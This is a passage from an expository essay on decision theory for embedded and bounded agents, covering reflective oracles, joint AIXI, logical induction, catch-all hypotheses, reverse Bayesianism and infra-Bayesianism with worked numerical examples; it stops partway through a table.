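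We could add Ann's new strategy to the list, but Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* why this may never end. Once Bob considers her new strategy possible, his own best strategy may change to one that Ann hasn't considered. Adding that strategy to her list can change her best strategy again. The players need a class of strategies that already contains the best strategies for anyone whose prior covers that class. Finding a large class of this kind is the *grain of truth problem*.

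### Matching pennies

In *matching pennies*, Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Ann wins 1 if the coins match, and Bob wins 1 if they differ. Wyeth and colleagues compare the game to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which a man has to guess which of two cups his opponent has poisoned, so he tries to work out what his opponent expects him to think. If Ann and Bob were programs that simulated each other before moving, Ann's program would simulate Bob's program simulating hers, and so on, so neither would ever finish.

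Suppose instead that they learn from experience, and that each follows a deterministic rule and cares only about the current round. If Ann gives Bob's rule some prior weight, she will eventually predict his moves almost perfectly and win every round by matching them. If Bob gives Ann's rule some prior weight, he will likewise learn to predict her moves and win every round by doing the opposite. They can't both win every round, so at least one of them must give the other's rule no weight.

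In the only equilibrium of a single round, both players choose at random with equal probabilities, so neither can exploit the other. But a Bayesian player has no reason to randomise unless both actions have exactly the same expected utility. If Ann gives heads a probability of 0.501, she will always show heads.

John Nachbar's *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) generalised the difficulty by showing that, for games like this one, no class of strategies can meet four conditions together. First, the players must be able to learn to predict each other. Second, each must have a nearly best response within the class. Third, the class must stay the same under simple changes, such as exchanging heads and tails. Fourth, for every strategy in the class that randomises, the class must also contain a deterministic strategy that only picks actions the randomising one plays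 with more than some minimum probability. Each condition seems modest, but if a class meets all of them except the second, a player will want to use a strategy that the opponent has ruled out.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young made the problem worse in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) by adding a small random amount to each payoff. Suppose Ann now gets 1.013 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails. She is indifferent only if she thinks Bob will show heads with probability exactly 1/2.013, or about 0.4968. Bob doesn't know her payoffs, so he has no reason to play heads with that frequency, and the chance that she predicts exactly that probability is zero. Ann will therefore always strictly prefer one side and never randomise. The same is true of Bob, so both players are deterministic and can't both predict each other. Foster and Young proved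 that such players almost certainly fail to learn to predict each other and never reach equilibrium.

### Oracles that answer at random

In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed the *reflective oracle* as a way around these results. It is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Each question is whether a given program, run on a given input, will output a 1 with a probability greater than some number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

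The random answers prevent contradictions. A program might ask the oracle whether the program itself will output a 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always says yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. If the oracle says yes 60 per cent of the time, the program outputs a 1 only 40 per cent of the time, so the oracle should have said no every time. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs a 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle may then give any answer, including a random one.

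Reflective oracles also handle programs that may never finish, which forced Solomonoff to use semimeasures. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle may divide the missing 0.2 between the two outputs in any way. For instance, it could treat the probability of a 1 as 0.45, as long as all its answers about this program are consistent with that number. Every program then defines a full probability distribution, and a Bayesian mixture of all these distributions belongs to the same class.

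Leike and his co-authors use this to solve the grain of truth problem. Let V(a) and V(b) be the values of two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that outputs a 1 with probability

[V(a) − V(b) + 1] / 2

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. If a is worth 0.7 and b is worth 0.3, the probability is 0.7, so the oracle says yes and the agent takes a. If the actions have equal value, the oracle may answer either way, and the agent loses nothing by following it. A program that can consult the oracle can therefore carry out the Bayes-optimal strategy. This places the strategy in the class that the agent's prior covers, so the agent can have a grain of truth even in a world that contains other agents just like it.

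Wyeth and colleagues explain how this avoids the two impossibility results. The class breaks Nachbar's last condition because it contains a strategy that in each round asks the oracle about the next program on a list and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class corresponds to some program on that list, so there is a round in which the contrary strategy is certain to act differently from it. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply because it needs payoffs that can vary by any real number, and the class contains only countably many games. The oracle can also assign the probability left over from programs that never finish so that each player's two actions have equal value. In matching pennies, Bayesian players who care almost entirely about the current round then show heads about half the time, because the oracle breaks their ties at random and not because they want to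 be unpredictable.

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues show that a program can produce estimates that converge to one. It first chooses rough answers to the first few questions and checks them by running the relevant programs for a limited time. It then adds questions, makes its answers more precise and runs the programs for longer. If the answers conflict, it changes an earlier one. Each early answer has only finitely many possible values, so the program eventually stops changing it, though we never know when this has happened.

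The 2016 paper claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem immediately applies to these players if they know the game and that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues say the paper didn't fully prove this. They supply the missing construction and find that the players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian.

If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth isn't enough to guarantee that they converge to an equilibrium. In an example from Leike and colleagues, Ann keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while Bob always shows heads, so Ann wins two thirds of the rounds and Bob wins the rest. Each could win every round by responding to the other's pattern, but their dogmatic priors lead them to expect zero reward forever if they deviate. Players who use Thompson sampling converge to an approximate equilibrium, even if at first they don't know that there are other players. This equilibrium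 covers only the situations they encounter, because they don't have to learn how the others would have responded to moves they never made.

All the players must also consult the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can differ in how they break ties and assign missing probability. Players who share one have already coordinated on one of the possible sets of mutually consistent beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify in general, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. They show that agents can include each other in their priors, but they don't explain how strangers would arrive at compatible ones.

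### Predicting one's own actions

An embedded agent's own choices are events in the world, but AIXI treats each action as an input from outside and doesn't predict it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes *joint AIXI*, which instead applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole history of actions and percepts.

Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about which world it is in. Suppose it assigns equal probability to two hypotheses. Under the first, it has a 90 per cent chance of pressing the left button, and under the second, a 10 per cent chance. When it considers pressing the left button, it calculates the consequences with a weight of 0.9 on the first hypothesis. Ordinary AIXI would leave both weights at 0.5, because its hypotheses don't assign probabilities to its actions.

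Joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class, so its prior doesn't contain the process that produces them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. They take a very simple world that copies each action, so the agent sees 1 when it does 1 and 0 when it does 0. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never fully learns this. Infinitely often, the probability it gives the correct percept is below one by at least some fixed amount. If that probability were at most 0.99 on a thousand such occasions, the agent's probability for the whole run of percepts would be at most about 0.00004, and it approaches zero as the run continues. For ordinary AIXI, the probability of the whole run can never fall below the prior weight of the copying world.

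The loss bound doesn't prevent this failure, because it now covers actions as well as percepts. For example, one hypothesis is that the agent's actions are fair coin tosses and the world copies them. This hypothesis loses one bit per round on the actions and nothing on the percepts. The bound ensures that joint AIXI's total loss isn't much greater, but some of that loss may fall on percepts that should have been easy to predict.

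Most of the trouble disappears if we rescale the predictions to sum to 1. Under Solomonoff's prior, the probabilities of the possible next digits can sum to less than 1, so joint AIXI might give the next digit a 0.6 chance of being 1 and a 0.2 chance of being 0. Dividing both by their sum gives 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter show that the rescaled predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic computable world that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary chooses the actions. No one has yet shown whether anything similar holds for worlds that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

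The negative result may never matter in practice, because joint AIXI chooses its own actions and, as Wyeth and Hutter admit, may never choose the harmful ones. They don't know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable worlds. They prefer the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle, since its prior does contain the process that generates its actions. But that version still has unlimited computing power, and they say it isn't clear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

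### Five dollars or ten

An agent that already knows which action it will take may be unable to compare its options. Bostrom's formula for expected utility uses P(w | a), the probability of a world given an action. Suppose Emmy can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. If she knows her own program and can deduce all its consequences, she already knows which bill she will take. The other action then has probability zero, so calculating P(w | a) for it requires dividing zero by zero.

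Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent that reasons by proof can take the five-dollar bill because it has proved that taking the ten would get it nothing. The agent searches for a proof of what it would get from each bill. If it finds a proof that taking the five is better, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the statement "If I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0." If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the five and get 5, so the first half of P would be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent wouldn't take the ten, and an "if" statement counts as true in logic when its condition is false. The agent can therefore prove that a proof of P would make P true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds a proof of P and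 takes the five.

An agent could avoid such errors by sometimes acting at random, so that it sees what each action leads to. But a random action may have different consequences from a habitual one. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an excellent judge of character interviewing someone for a job as a security guard. The interviewer may not foresee a theft that happens at random, but would never hire a habitual thief. The applicant could therefore learn from random thefts that stealing pays, become a habitual thief, and no longer be hired.

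### Agents that resemble each other

For Meulemans and colleagues, the connection between an agent's choice and its beliefs can be an advantage. Their *embedded Bayesian agents* have priors over "universes", each of which describes the agent as well as its surroundings. Suppose that Ann plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before, against someone who thinks much as she does. If she believes that the other player will make the same choice as her with probability s, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3s, and defecting has an expected payoff of

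s × 1 + (1 − s) × 4 = 4 − 3s.

She should cooperate if s is greater than 2/3. Against an exact copy of herself, s is 1, so she gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

This is the reasoning of *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. *Causal decision theory* considers only what an action causes. Ann's choice doesn't cause her copy's choice, and she gets 1 more by defecting whatever the copy does, so causal decision theory recommends defecting. Bostrom's formula conditions on the action, so it also gives the evidential answer if the agent's prior links the two choices. The paper argues that this answer is the rational one for an embedded agent, but many defenders of causal decision theory would disagree.

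Meulemans and colleagues attribute the link between the choices to the preference for simplicity. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000. A universe with two copies needs only slightly more than 1,000, because its program can use the same description twice. A Solomonoff prior therefore favours universes in which agents resemble each other. Expecting resemblance seems reasonable for several AI systems built from the same model, which is one of the paper's examples. But a short description is weak evidence that a particular stranger thinks as Ann does.

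Meulemans and colleagues first assume that every agent's prior contains a grain of truth about the whole universe, and prove that the agents then approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does nearly as well as it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how the others resemble it. Further conditions are needed to ensure that those beliefs about resemblance are accurate. To justify the initial assumption, they construct a "reflective universal inductor", which is an alternative to a reflective oracle and can predict universes containing agents that use the same inductor. These agents are again ideal, so the construction shows that such beliefs can be consistent, but not that Emmy could calculate them.

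### Certain of every theorem

All these ideal agents are *logically omniscient*, meaning they know everything that follows from their beliefs. This is hard to avoid for an agent with a prior over possible worlds. If every world in the prior is logically possible, each theorem of logic is true in all of them, so its probability is the sum of all the worlds' probabilities, which is one. An agent that isn't sure whether 181 × 457 is 82,717 must give some probability to a logically impossible world.

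Emmy can't meet this standard even for arithmetic. Demski and Garrabrant explain that Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable probability distribution is consistent with every consequence of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. If Emmy uses a computable prior over mathematical claims, none of her hypotheses is correct. They add that if she simply conditionalizes on each new proof, her probabilities for unproved claims can swing back and forth without ever becoming reasonable.

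In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed replacing logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows. Someone who knows a rule and knows that its conditions hold could then remain uncertain of the conclusion until she puts the two together. This describes people well, but it sets a very low standard for their reasoning. It also exposes them to sure losses, because anyone who has worked out more of the consequences can offer them bets that they will wrongly regard as fair.

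Daniel Garber suggested a more limited change in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983). He treated "theory T implies E" as a simple statement that can have a probability between zero and one. The agent doesn't have to analyse what T and E mean, but if it accepts both T and the claim that T implies E, it must accept E. Garber wanted to explain how a theory can gain support from facts that scientists already know. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory when Einstein found in 1915 that general relativity accounted for it. Suppose that a physicist gives general relativity a probability of 0.2. She thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of implying the observed orbit if it is true, and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. When she learns that it does imply the orbit, its probability rises to

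(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.56.

She has learned something new about the theory, not about Mercury. Garber's agent still has to be certain of every truth that depends only on words such as "and", "or" and "not", even when there are too many cases for a person to check.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors, keeps the idea of a sure loss but limits who may offer the bets. It describes a market that sells tickets on mathematical statements, each of which pays 1 if the statement is true. The prices, which change every day, serve as the agent's probabilities. A slow but reliable program keeps publishing new theorems. A trader is any efficiently computable rule for buying and selling tickets based on past and current prices. A trader *exploits* the market if, across the outcomes that the published theorems haven't yet ruled out, its possible losses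 stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no trader can exploit it.

Suppose that every day traders can buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if some distant digit of pi is a 7, long before anyone can calculate that digit. If the price stays at 0.30 and a tenth of the digits turn out to be 7s, a trader that sells one ticket a day gains an average of 0.20 on each. Its profit is about 200 after a thousand tickets and can grow without limit. The criterion rules this out, so the market's prices must settle near 0.10 unless some efficient rule can predict the digits better.

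Garrabrant and his co-authors also gave an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. It gradually adds traders from a list of all of them and limits how much each can lose. Each day it looks for prices at which the traders together can't make a significant profit, whatever the truth turns out to be. A fixed-point theorem ensures that such prices exist, as one does for Nash equilibria and reflective oracles.

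The resulting probabilities converge to limits that obey the rules of probability and give every theorem a probability of one. If an efficient program can generate a series of theorems, the market comes to give them high probabilities as they come up, often long before the slow program proves them. The algorithm needs a list of all efficient traders, which a computer can generate, but not a list of logically possible worlds.

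The prices may be badly wrong for any finite length of time before they become good, and running the algorithm takes far too long for practical use. A trader with more computing power than the criterion allows may also be able to exploit the market. The criterion also doesn't specify how Emmy should act on her probabilities. If the market gives a probability near 1 to her taking the five dollars, its estimate of what would have happened with the ten can still be badly wrong, and she may never take the ten to find out.

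## How can an agent reason without a complete collection of worlds?

Decision theorists have proposed several ways for an agent like Emmy to choose with an incomplete list of worlds. The agent can keep the list short and use it only for decisions where the omissions do no harm. It can add worlds when someone thinks of them. Or it can replace its single prior with a set of probability distributions and guard against the worst of them.

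### Small worlds

The umbrella table is what Savage called a *small world*. Each row groups many states of a full description of the world, and the consequences are coarse too. "Dry under an umbrella" is a final outcome in the table, but it is a gamble in the full description because the umbrella might break or be left on a train.

Savage worried that a small world could give different probabilities from the full description. His theorem derives a person's probabilities from her bets, and assumes that a prize is worth the same to her in every state. Suppose the prizes are seats at an open-air concert tomorrow. A front seat is worth 8 to her if the day is dry and 2 if it rains, and a back seat is worth 4 if it is dry and 1 if it rains. Her credence in rain is 0.4. A bet that wins her a front seat if it rains is therefore worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to her, and a bet that wins her one if it is dry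 is worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8.

If someone treats a front seat as a single consequence, her bets will seem to show that she gives rain a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 4.8), or one seventh. Bets for back seats give the same figure, so her preferences don't reveal the mistake. But a probability of one seventh would lead her to leave her umbrella at home, when she should carry it because her actual probability is 0.4. The mistake disappears if we count a front seat in the sun and a front seat in the rain as different consequences. Savage thought that this would seldom mislead people, but he couldn't offer a practical test for the mistake.

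In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), James Joyce proposed that a person may rely on a small world only if she is committed to the view that she would make the same choice if she worked through the decision in full detail. Jeffrey's method of averaging helps to meet this condition, because using it to split a row of the table into finer rows changes no expected utility.

However, thinking about a new distinction often changes the probabilities as well. Once the umbrella-carrier asks whether the forecaster is sincere, it may no longer accept that a wet forecast makes rain 75 per cent likely. To satisfy Joyce's condition, it would need an opinion about the result of an analysis it hasn't done.

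Binmore restricts Bayesian decision theory to small worlds, where a person can always "look before she leaps", to adapt a proverb Savage used. She can consider every observation she might make, decide what she would believe after each, and adjust these judgments until they are consistent. Her prior merely summarises the finished judgments, so conditionalization only recovers what she has already decided to believe. In a large world she can't list all the possible observations beforehand, so she has to work out how to respond to some of them when they occur. Binmore therefore denies that Bayes's rule explains how scientists should learn from experience.

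Under this restriction, the theory doesn't apply to many of the problems where people most want guidance, such as choosing between theories in physics. The agent also has no way to check whether it is in a small world. The umbrella decision, for example, looks like a small world until the forecaster lies. The states of a small world must cover every case that matters to the decision, though they don't have to describe everything. On Binmore's account, the agent must also be able to list everything it might observe.

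### The catch-all hypothesis

If the agent can't be sure that its list covers every relevant case, it can add an entry for whatever is missing. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, give the example of a food inspector who tests dishes for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen takes the legal precautions and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. All five dishes she orders test positive. If she considered both cases equally likely at first, the odds are now 3.2 million to one that the kitchen is careless. But she begins to suspect that her test strips are contaminated and would give a positive result for any dish, rather than concluding that the kitchen is careless.

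An ordinary Bayesian can't add this hypothesis after the tests. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore give the inspector a *catch-all hypothesis*, which is true if every hypothesis on her list is false. When she thinks of a new hypothesis, she takes it out of the catch-all and gives it some of the catch-all's probability. The philosopher John Earman called this "shaving off".

The difficulty is to say how probable the evidence is if the catch-all is true. Let τ be the prior probability of the catch-all, and x(E) the probability it gives to evidence E. The total probability of E is

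P(E) = Σ P(Hᵢ) P(E | Hᵢ) + τ x(E),

where the sum runs over the hypotheses on the list. To calculate x(E), the inspector would have to average over all the hypotheses that nobody has formulated. Suppose she gives the catch-all a prior of 0.1 and each kitchen hypothesis 0.45. If the catch-all makes five positive tests as probable as the careless kitchen does, her posterior for the careless kitchen is 0.82. If it makes them certain, the posterior is about 0.001. Nothing in the statement "none of the above" favours either figure.

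Abner Shimony, who discussed the catch-all in 1970, suggested leaving it without a numerical prior. Wenmackers and Romeijn develop this idea in two ways. Their "vocal" agent keeps τ and x in its calculations as symbols without values. Their "silent" agent states every probability on the assumption that one of the listed hypotheses is true, so both symbols drop out. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, prefer the silent agent, because it is unclear what the vocal agent's symbols mean. The silent agent's probabilities are easy to calculate, but the inspector can't learn from them how likely she is to have overlooked something, which she needs to know if she is about to close the restaurant.

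### Reverse Bayesianism

The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, study what should happen to the old probabilities when a new possibility appears. Suppose that a person is about to draw a ball from an urn, and thinks it must be red or blue, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. She then learns that some urns also contain green balls, and gives green a probability of 0.25. The remaining 0.75 has to be shared between red and blue, and Karni and Vierø's rule keeps their ratio at three to two:

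| Colour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 |
| Blue | 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 |
| Green | not considered | 0.25 |

The rule reverses conditionalization. If she later learned that the ball wasn't green, she would divide 0.45 and 0.30 by 0.75 and return to 0.6 and 0.4. The rule doesn't determine the 0.25 probability of green, which she has to choose herself.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms about preferences. One axiom is that a person's ranking of lotteries with known chances shouldn't change because she has become aware of new acts. In later work, they show that the rule can hold even if she doesn't maximise expected utility, as long as her choices reflect a single probability distribution. They also quote the economist Kelvin Lancaster, who complained that in the standard theory of consumers, we can't use someone's complete preferences among existing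 goods to infer anything about her preferences once a new good arrives. A theory of belief would have the same fault if people had to rebuild all their beliefs from scratch whenever they had a new idea.

In *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021), Mahtani objects that the rule can make incompatible demands. Suppose someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin and believes that every such coin has a lion on its tails side. She gives heads, tails and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each. She then learns that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads and tails should stay equally probable, because the coin is still fair. But if heads and "lion" also stay equally probable, Stonehenge gets no probability. She can keep only one of these ratios, and the rule doesn't specify which. Her old probabilities don't help her choose, because "tails" and "lion" were true in exactly the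 same worlds on her list before she learned of the Stonehenge design.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), describe cases where a new possibility should change the ratio between the probabilities of old ones. In one, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she claimed to be working late. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair rather than just good friends. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday. This should make him think an affair less likely relative to friendship, because friendship can now explain what he saw.

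The food inspector's case has the same structure. Contaminated strips are compatible with either kind of kitchen, and they make the tests useless for telling which kind it is. If she gives contamination a prior of 0.001, independently of the state of the kitchen, its probability after five positive tests is about 0.86. The probability that the kitchen is careful rises from less than one in three million to about 0.43. The ratio of 3.2 million to one between careless and careful now holds only if the strips are clean, a condition she hadn't specified before she thought of contamination. Reverse Bayesianism gives the right answer for the urn because the existence of green balls has no bearing on whether red is more probable than blue. It is a sensible default in such cases, but the agent has to decide whether its own case is one of them.

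De Canson (2020), in *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, argues that awareness always grows by *refinement*, which divides a possibility the agent already had. The rival view is that it grows by *expansion*, which adds a possibility outside the old ones. On de Canson's view, the person with the urn should have given some probability to "another colour" from the start. She might have given 0.45 to red, 0.30 to blue and 0.25 to another colour. When she learns about green balls, she might divide the 0.25 into 0.20 for green and 0.05 for any other colour, and her probabilities for red and blue needn't change.

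Critics object that refinement requires a catch-all, and that nobody can justify a particular credence in one. De Canson replies that agents need a catch-all on either view, because they shouldn't be certain of anything they haven't observed, including that their list is complete. She also denies that the catch-all is uniquely hard to assign a credence to. Part of her case depends on her general view that no coherent credence about the unobserved is better justified than any other. However, she argues that people who reject this view should reach the same conclusion about the catch-all. Her defence is stronger for the catch-all's prior than for its likelihood. Even someone who gives "another colour" a probability of 0.25 may have no idea what evidence to expect if it is true.

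Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine. Each person assigns a probability to making such a discovery, and a utility to consequences that she can't describe and that may not exist. She can then choose between, for example, a familiar treatment and an experimental one with unknown side effects. The catch-all makes her list complete by definition, but to calculate an expected utility she must still put numbers on an entry whose contents she doesn't know.

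### Finding the truth late

An agent that adds hypotheses as it goes may eventually add the true one. If its prior had contained this hypothesis from the beginning, its predictions would have converged to the truth, as Blackwell and Dubins proved. Sterkenburg and de Heide found that Wenmackers and Romeijn's agents have the same guarantee from the moment they add the true hypothesis if only finitely many hypotheses arrive afterwards, because after the last one the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. The guarantee fails if new hypotheses never stop arriving.

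It is easy to make the silent agent fail in this way. Suppose a coin is fair and the agent's list includes this hypothesis. Every so often, somebody proposes that the next toss is certain to land heads, and the agent gives the proposal a probability of 0.2. If the coin is fair under all its other hypotheses, the agent's probability for heads on that toss is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, instead of the correct 0.5. The agent makes this mistake infinitely often.

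We might try to prevent this by limiting the total prior for new hypotheses to 1/2. Suppose the first takes half of this reserve, the next a quarter, and so on, so the tenth gets a prior of 1/2048. Its inventor has seen the data and can design it to give all the tosses so far a probability of one. Suppose each new hypothesis also gives heads a probability of 0.9 on the next toss and treats all later tosses as fair. If 20 tosses have passed since the ninth arrived, every older hypothesis has given those tosses a probability of at most two in a million. The tenth therefore enters with odds of more than 250 to one over all the others combined, and the agent predicts heads with a probability of about 0.9. The next tosses will undo the damage, but an eleventh hypothesis can repeat it after a slightly longer wait.

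The loss bound doesn't cover this agent, even though the true hypothesis keeps a fixed prior weight throughout, because the bound applies to an agent that makes all its predictions with one mixture. This agent made its early predictions with a shorter list of hypotheses and rewrote its prior after seeing the data. Each new hypothesis adds about 0.7 bits to its loss on average, compared with predicting 1/2, and these losses add up without limit. Earman feared that later theories would start with too little probability to have a chance, but De Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, sees a greater danger here that they keep receiving too much.

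Sterkenburg and de Heide repair the agent by giving new hypotheses no credit for fitting old data. When a hypothesis arrives, the agent treats it as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the agent did. The hypothesis therefore starts with a posterior equal to the prior it was assigned from the reserve, and it can gain weight only by predicting later observations well. Once the true hypothesis has arrived, the agent's predictions for the next observation converge to the truth with probability one, whatever rule generates the other hypotheses. De Heide conjectures that the agent's beliefs about the whole infinite future also converge, but has no proof.

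Wenmackers and Romeijn designed their agents so that old evidence could support a new theory, as Mercury's orbit supported general relativity. The repair gives this up, so the inspector has to ignore the five positive tests that made her suspect the strips. If contamination enters with a probability of 0.001 and the careless kitchen has nearly all the rest, each further positive test multiplies the odds on contamination by five, and she needs five more positive tests before contamination becomes the more probable explanation. De Heide notes that some philosophers think it right to discount the old evidence, because the inspector has already used it to think of the hypothesis.

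Neither version of the agent can think of new hypotheses or determine when to look for them, though a model check might prompt a search. The prior no longer has to be complete at the start, but the guarantee applies only once somebody formulates the exactly true hypothesis. If nobody does, the agent is in the same position as any other Bayesian with a misspecified prior.

### Preparing for the worst

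The remaining approach lets the agent's hypotheses be *credal sets*, which are sets of probability distributions, so the agent doesn't have to find the exact truth. In Ellsberg's urn, with 100 red balls and 200 that are green or blue in unknown proportion, a natural credal set contains one distribution for every possible mix. The probability of red is 1/3 in all of them, but the probability of green ranges from 0 to 2/3. An agent can then judge each act by its *worst case*, the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives it. In the worst case, a bet on red wins with probability 1/3 and a bet on green with probability 0, so the agent prefers red. A bet on green-or-blue wins with probability 2/3 in the worst case and a bet on red-or-blue with probability 1/3, so the agent also prefers green-or-blue, and no single prior can explain both preferences.

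Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel built *infra-Bayesianism* on this idea. An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over credal sets, so it can give probabilities to some things and leave others open. For example, one hypothesis might be that every second digit in a sequence is 0, with no restriction on the others. An ordinary hypothesis would have to include probabilities for all the digits, even if the process behind half of them is too complex for the agent to compute.

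A bet on two yes-or-no questions illustrates the difference. Each answer is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", independently of the other. A predictor chooses which question to ask. The agent may bet on the answer or decline. If it bets, it wins 1.1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. The predictor is good at working out both the true answers and how the agent would bet.

Bob is a Bayesian who treats the answers as coin flips that have nothing to do with the predictor's choice. He expects 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 from each bet, so he always accepts. But he would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time. Otherwise the predictor can find a question that he will get wrong, so his average result is

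0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475.

Over 100 rounds, he should expect to lose 47.5. An infra-Bayesian called Ingrid also believes that the answers are even and independent, but her credal set contains every way the predictor's choice could depend on them. Each way of betting has a worst-case expected result of −0.475, and declining is always worth 0, so she declines.

Bob is coherent, although some defenders of infra-Bayesianism call this a Dutch book against him. His list leaves out predictors who choose their questions cleverly, just as the football fan's list left out draws. A Bayesian can reply that Bob needs a better prior. Suppose that he gives the clever predictor a probability of 1 per cent. Each loss multiplies the odds on this hypothesis by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each win halves them. Bob should stop betting once the hypothesis's probability exceeds about 0.095, which typically happens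 after about 18 rounds. By then he has lost between 8 and 9 on average.

This reply works for any predictor whose strategy Bob can include in his prior. But a predictor that simulates Bob has to do more computation than Bob does, so a computable Bob with limited resources may not be able to represent it exactly. Ingrid doesn't need to represent it exactly, because her set contains the predictor's strategy without describing how the predictor works.

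### The price of caution

Ingrid declines the bet from the first round, so if the predictor is actually choosing questions by tossing a coin, she passes up an average of 0.05 per round. A larger credal set can make an agent far more timid. Suppose an agent deciding whether to carry an umbrella has a credal set containing every distribution over sequences of wet and dry days. Carrying the umbrella is worth at least 6, and going without it might be worth 0, so the agent carries it. The agent will still carry it after a thousand dry days in a row, because the set still contains distributions on which rain is certain the next day.

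A prior over several credal sets can reduce the problem. If one set limits the chance of rain to at most a tenth each day, independently of other days, the agent can gradually come to rely on that set. Another decision rule, *minimax regret*, which Savage discussed, can also help. It compares each act with the best act in the same circumstances and minimises the largest possible shortfall. Going without an umbrella falls 8 short of the best act on a rainy day, and carrying one falls 4 short on a dry day. If the agent carries the umbrella with probability 2/3, its expected shortfall is 8/3 whether or not it rains, which is the lowest maximum it can guarantee. It goes out without an umbrella a third of the time, whereas the worst-case agent never does.

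Agents with credal sets can also abandon their own plans. Suppose someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn, and a worst-case agent wins a prize worth 1 if the ball is blue. If it isn't blue, the agent is told so and can then bet on red or green for the same prize. Before the draw, the agent plans to bet on green, because that plan wins on every green or blue ball and so guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning, while planning to bet on red guarantees only 1/3. When the agent learns that the ball isn't blue, it conditions every distribution in its set on this news. A bet on green now has no chance of winning if the urn contains no green balls, while a bet on red has at least a 1/3 chance under every distribution, so the agent switches to red.

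Kosoy and Appel prevent the switch by changing how the agent learns. For each distribution in its set, the agent keeps track of how probable the news was and how much utility it expected if the news had been different. Under the distribution without green balls, the bet on green can no longer win, but it had a 2/3 chance of winning with a blue ball. When the agent takes that chance into account, green is still the better bet. The drawback is that its choice between red and green depends on the prize for a blue ball, even after it learns that the ball isn't blue. A Bayesian agent can ignore such prizes once it knows that it hasn't won them.

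Kosoy and Appel seek a weaker guarantee than convergence to the truth. Under suitable conditions, an infra-Bayesian agent should eventually do about as well as the worst case of any credal set in its prior that contains the true environment. Ingrid can have this guarantee without knowing how the predictor chooses, but one of her sets must contain the truth. If the predictor could also change the answers after hearing her bets, her assumption that they are even coin flips would exclude the true environment. The set of all distributions over her possible observations is certain to contain the truth, but it rarely guarantees her more than she could get by declining every risk.

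### Ignorance inside the universal prior

Solomonoff's universal prior already leaves some probability unassigned, because some programs stop printing. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose to treat this missing probability as ignorance. A semimeasure ν then represents the credal set of all full probability distributions p for which

p(A) ≥ ν(A)

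for every event A. These are the distributions we get by sharing out the missing probability in every possible way.

Suppose that the next digit is the last one the agent cares about, and that a semimeasure gives a 1 a probability of 0.3 and a 0 a probability of 0.5, with 0.2 missing. The agent gets a utility of 10 from a 1 and 2 from a 0. The expected utility depends on what we do with the missing 0.2:

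| Treatment of the missing probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|
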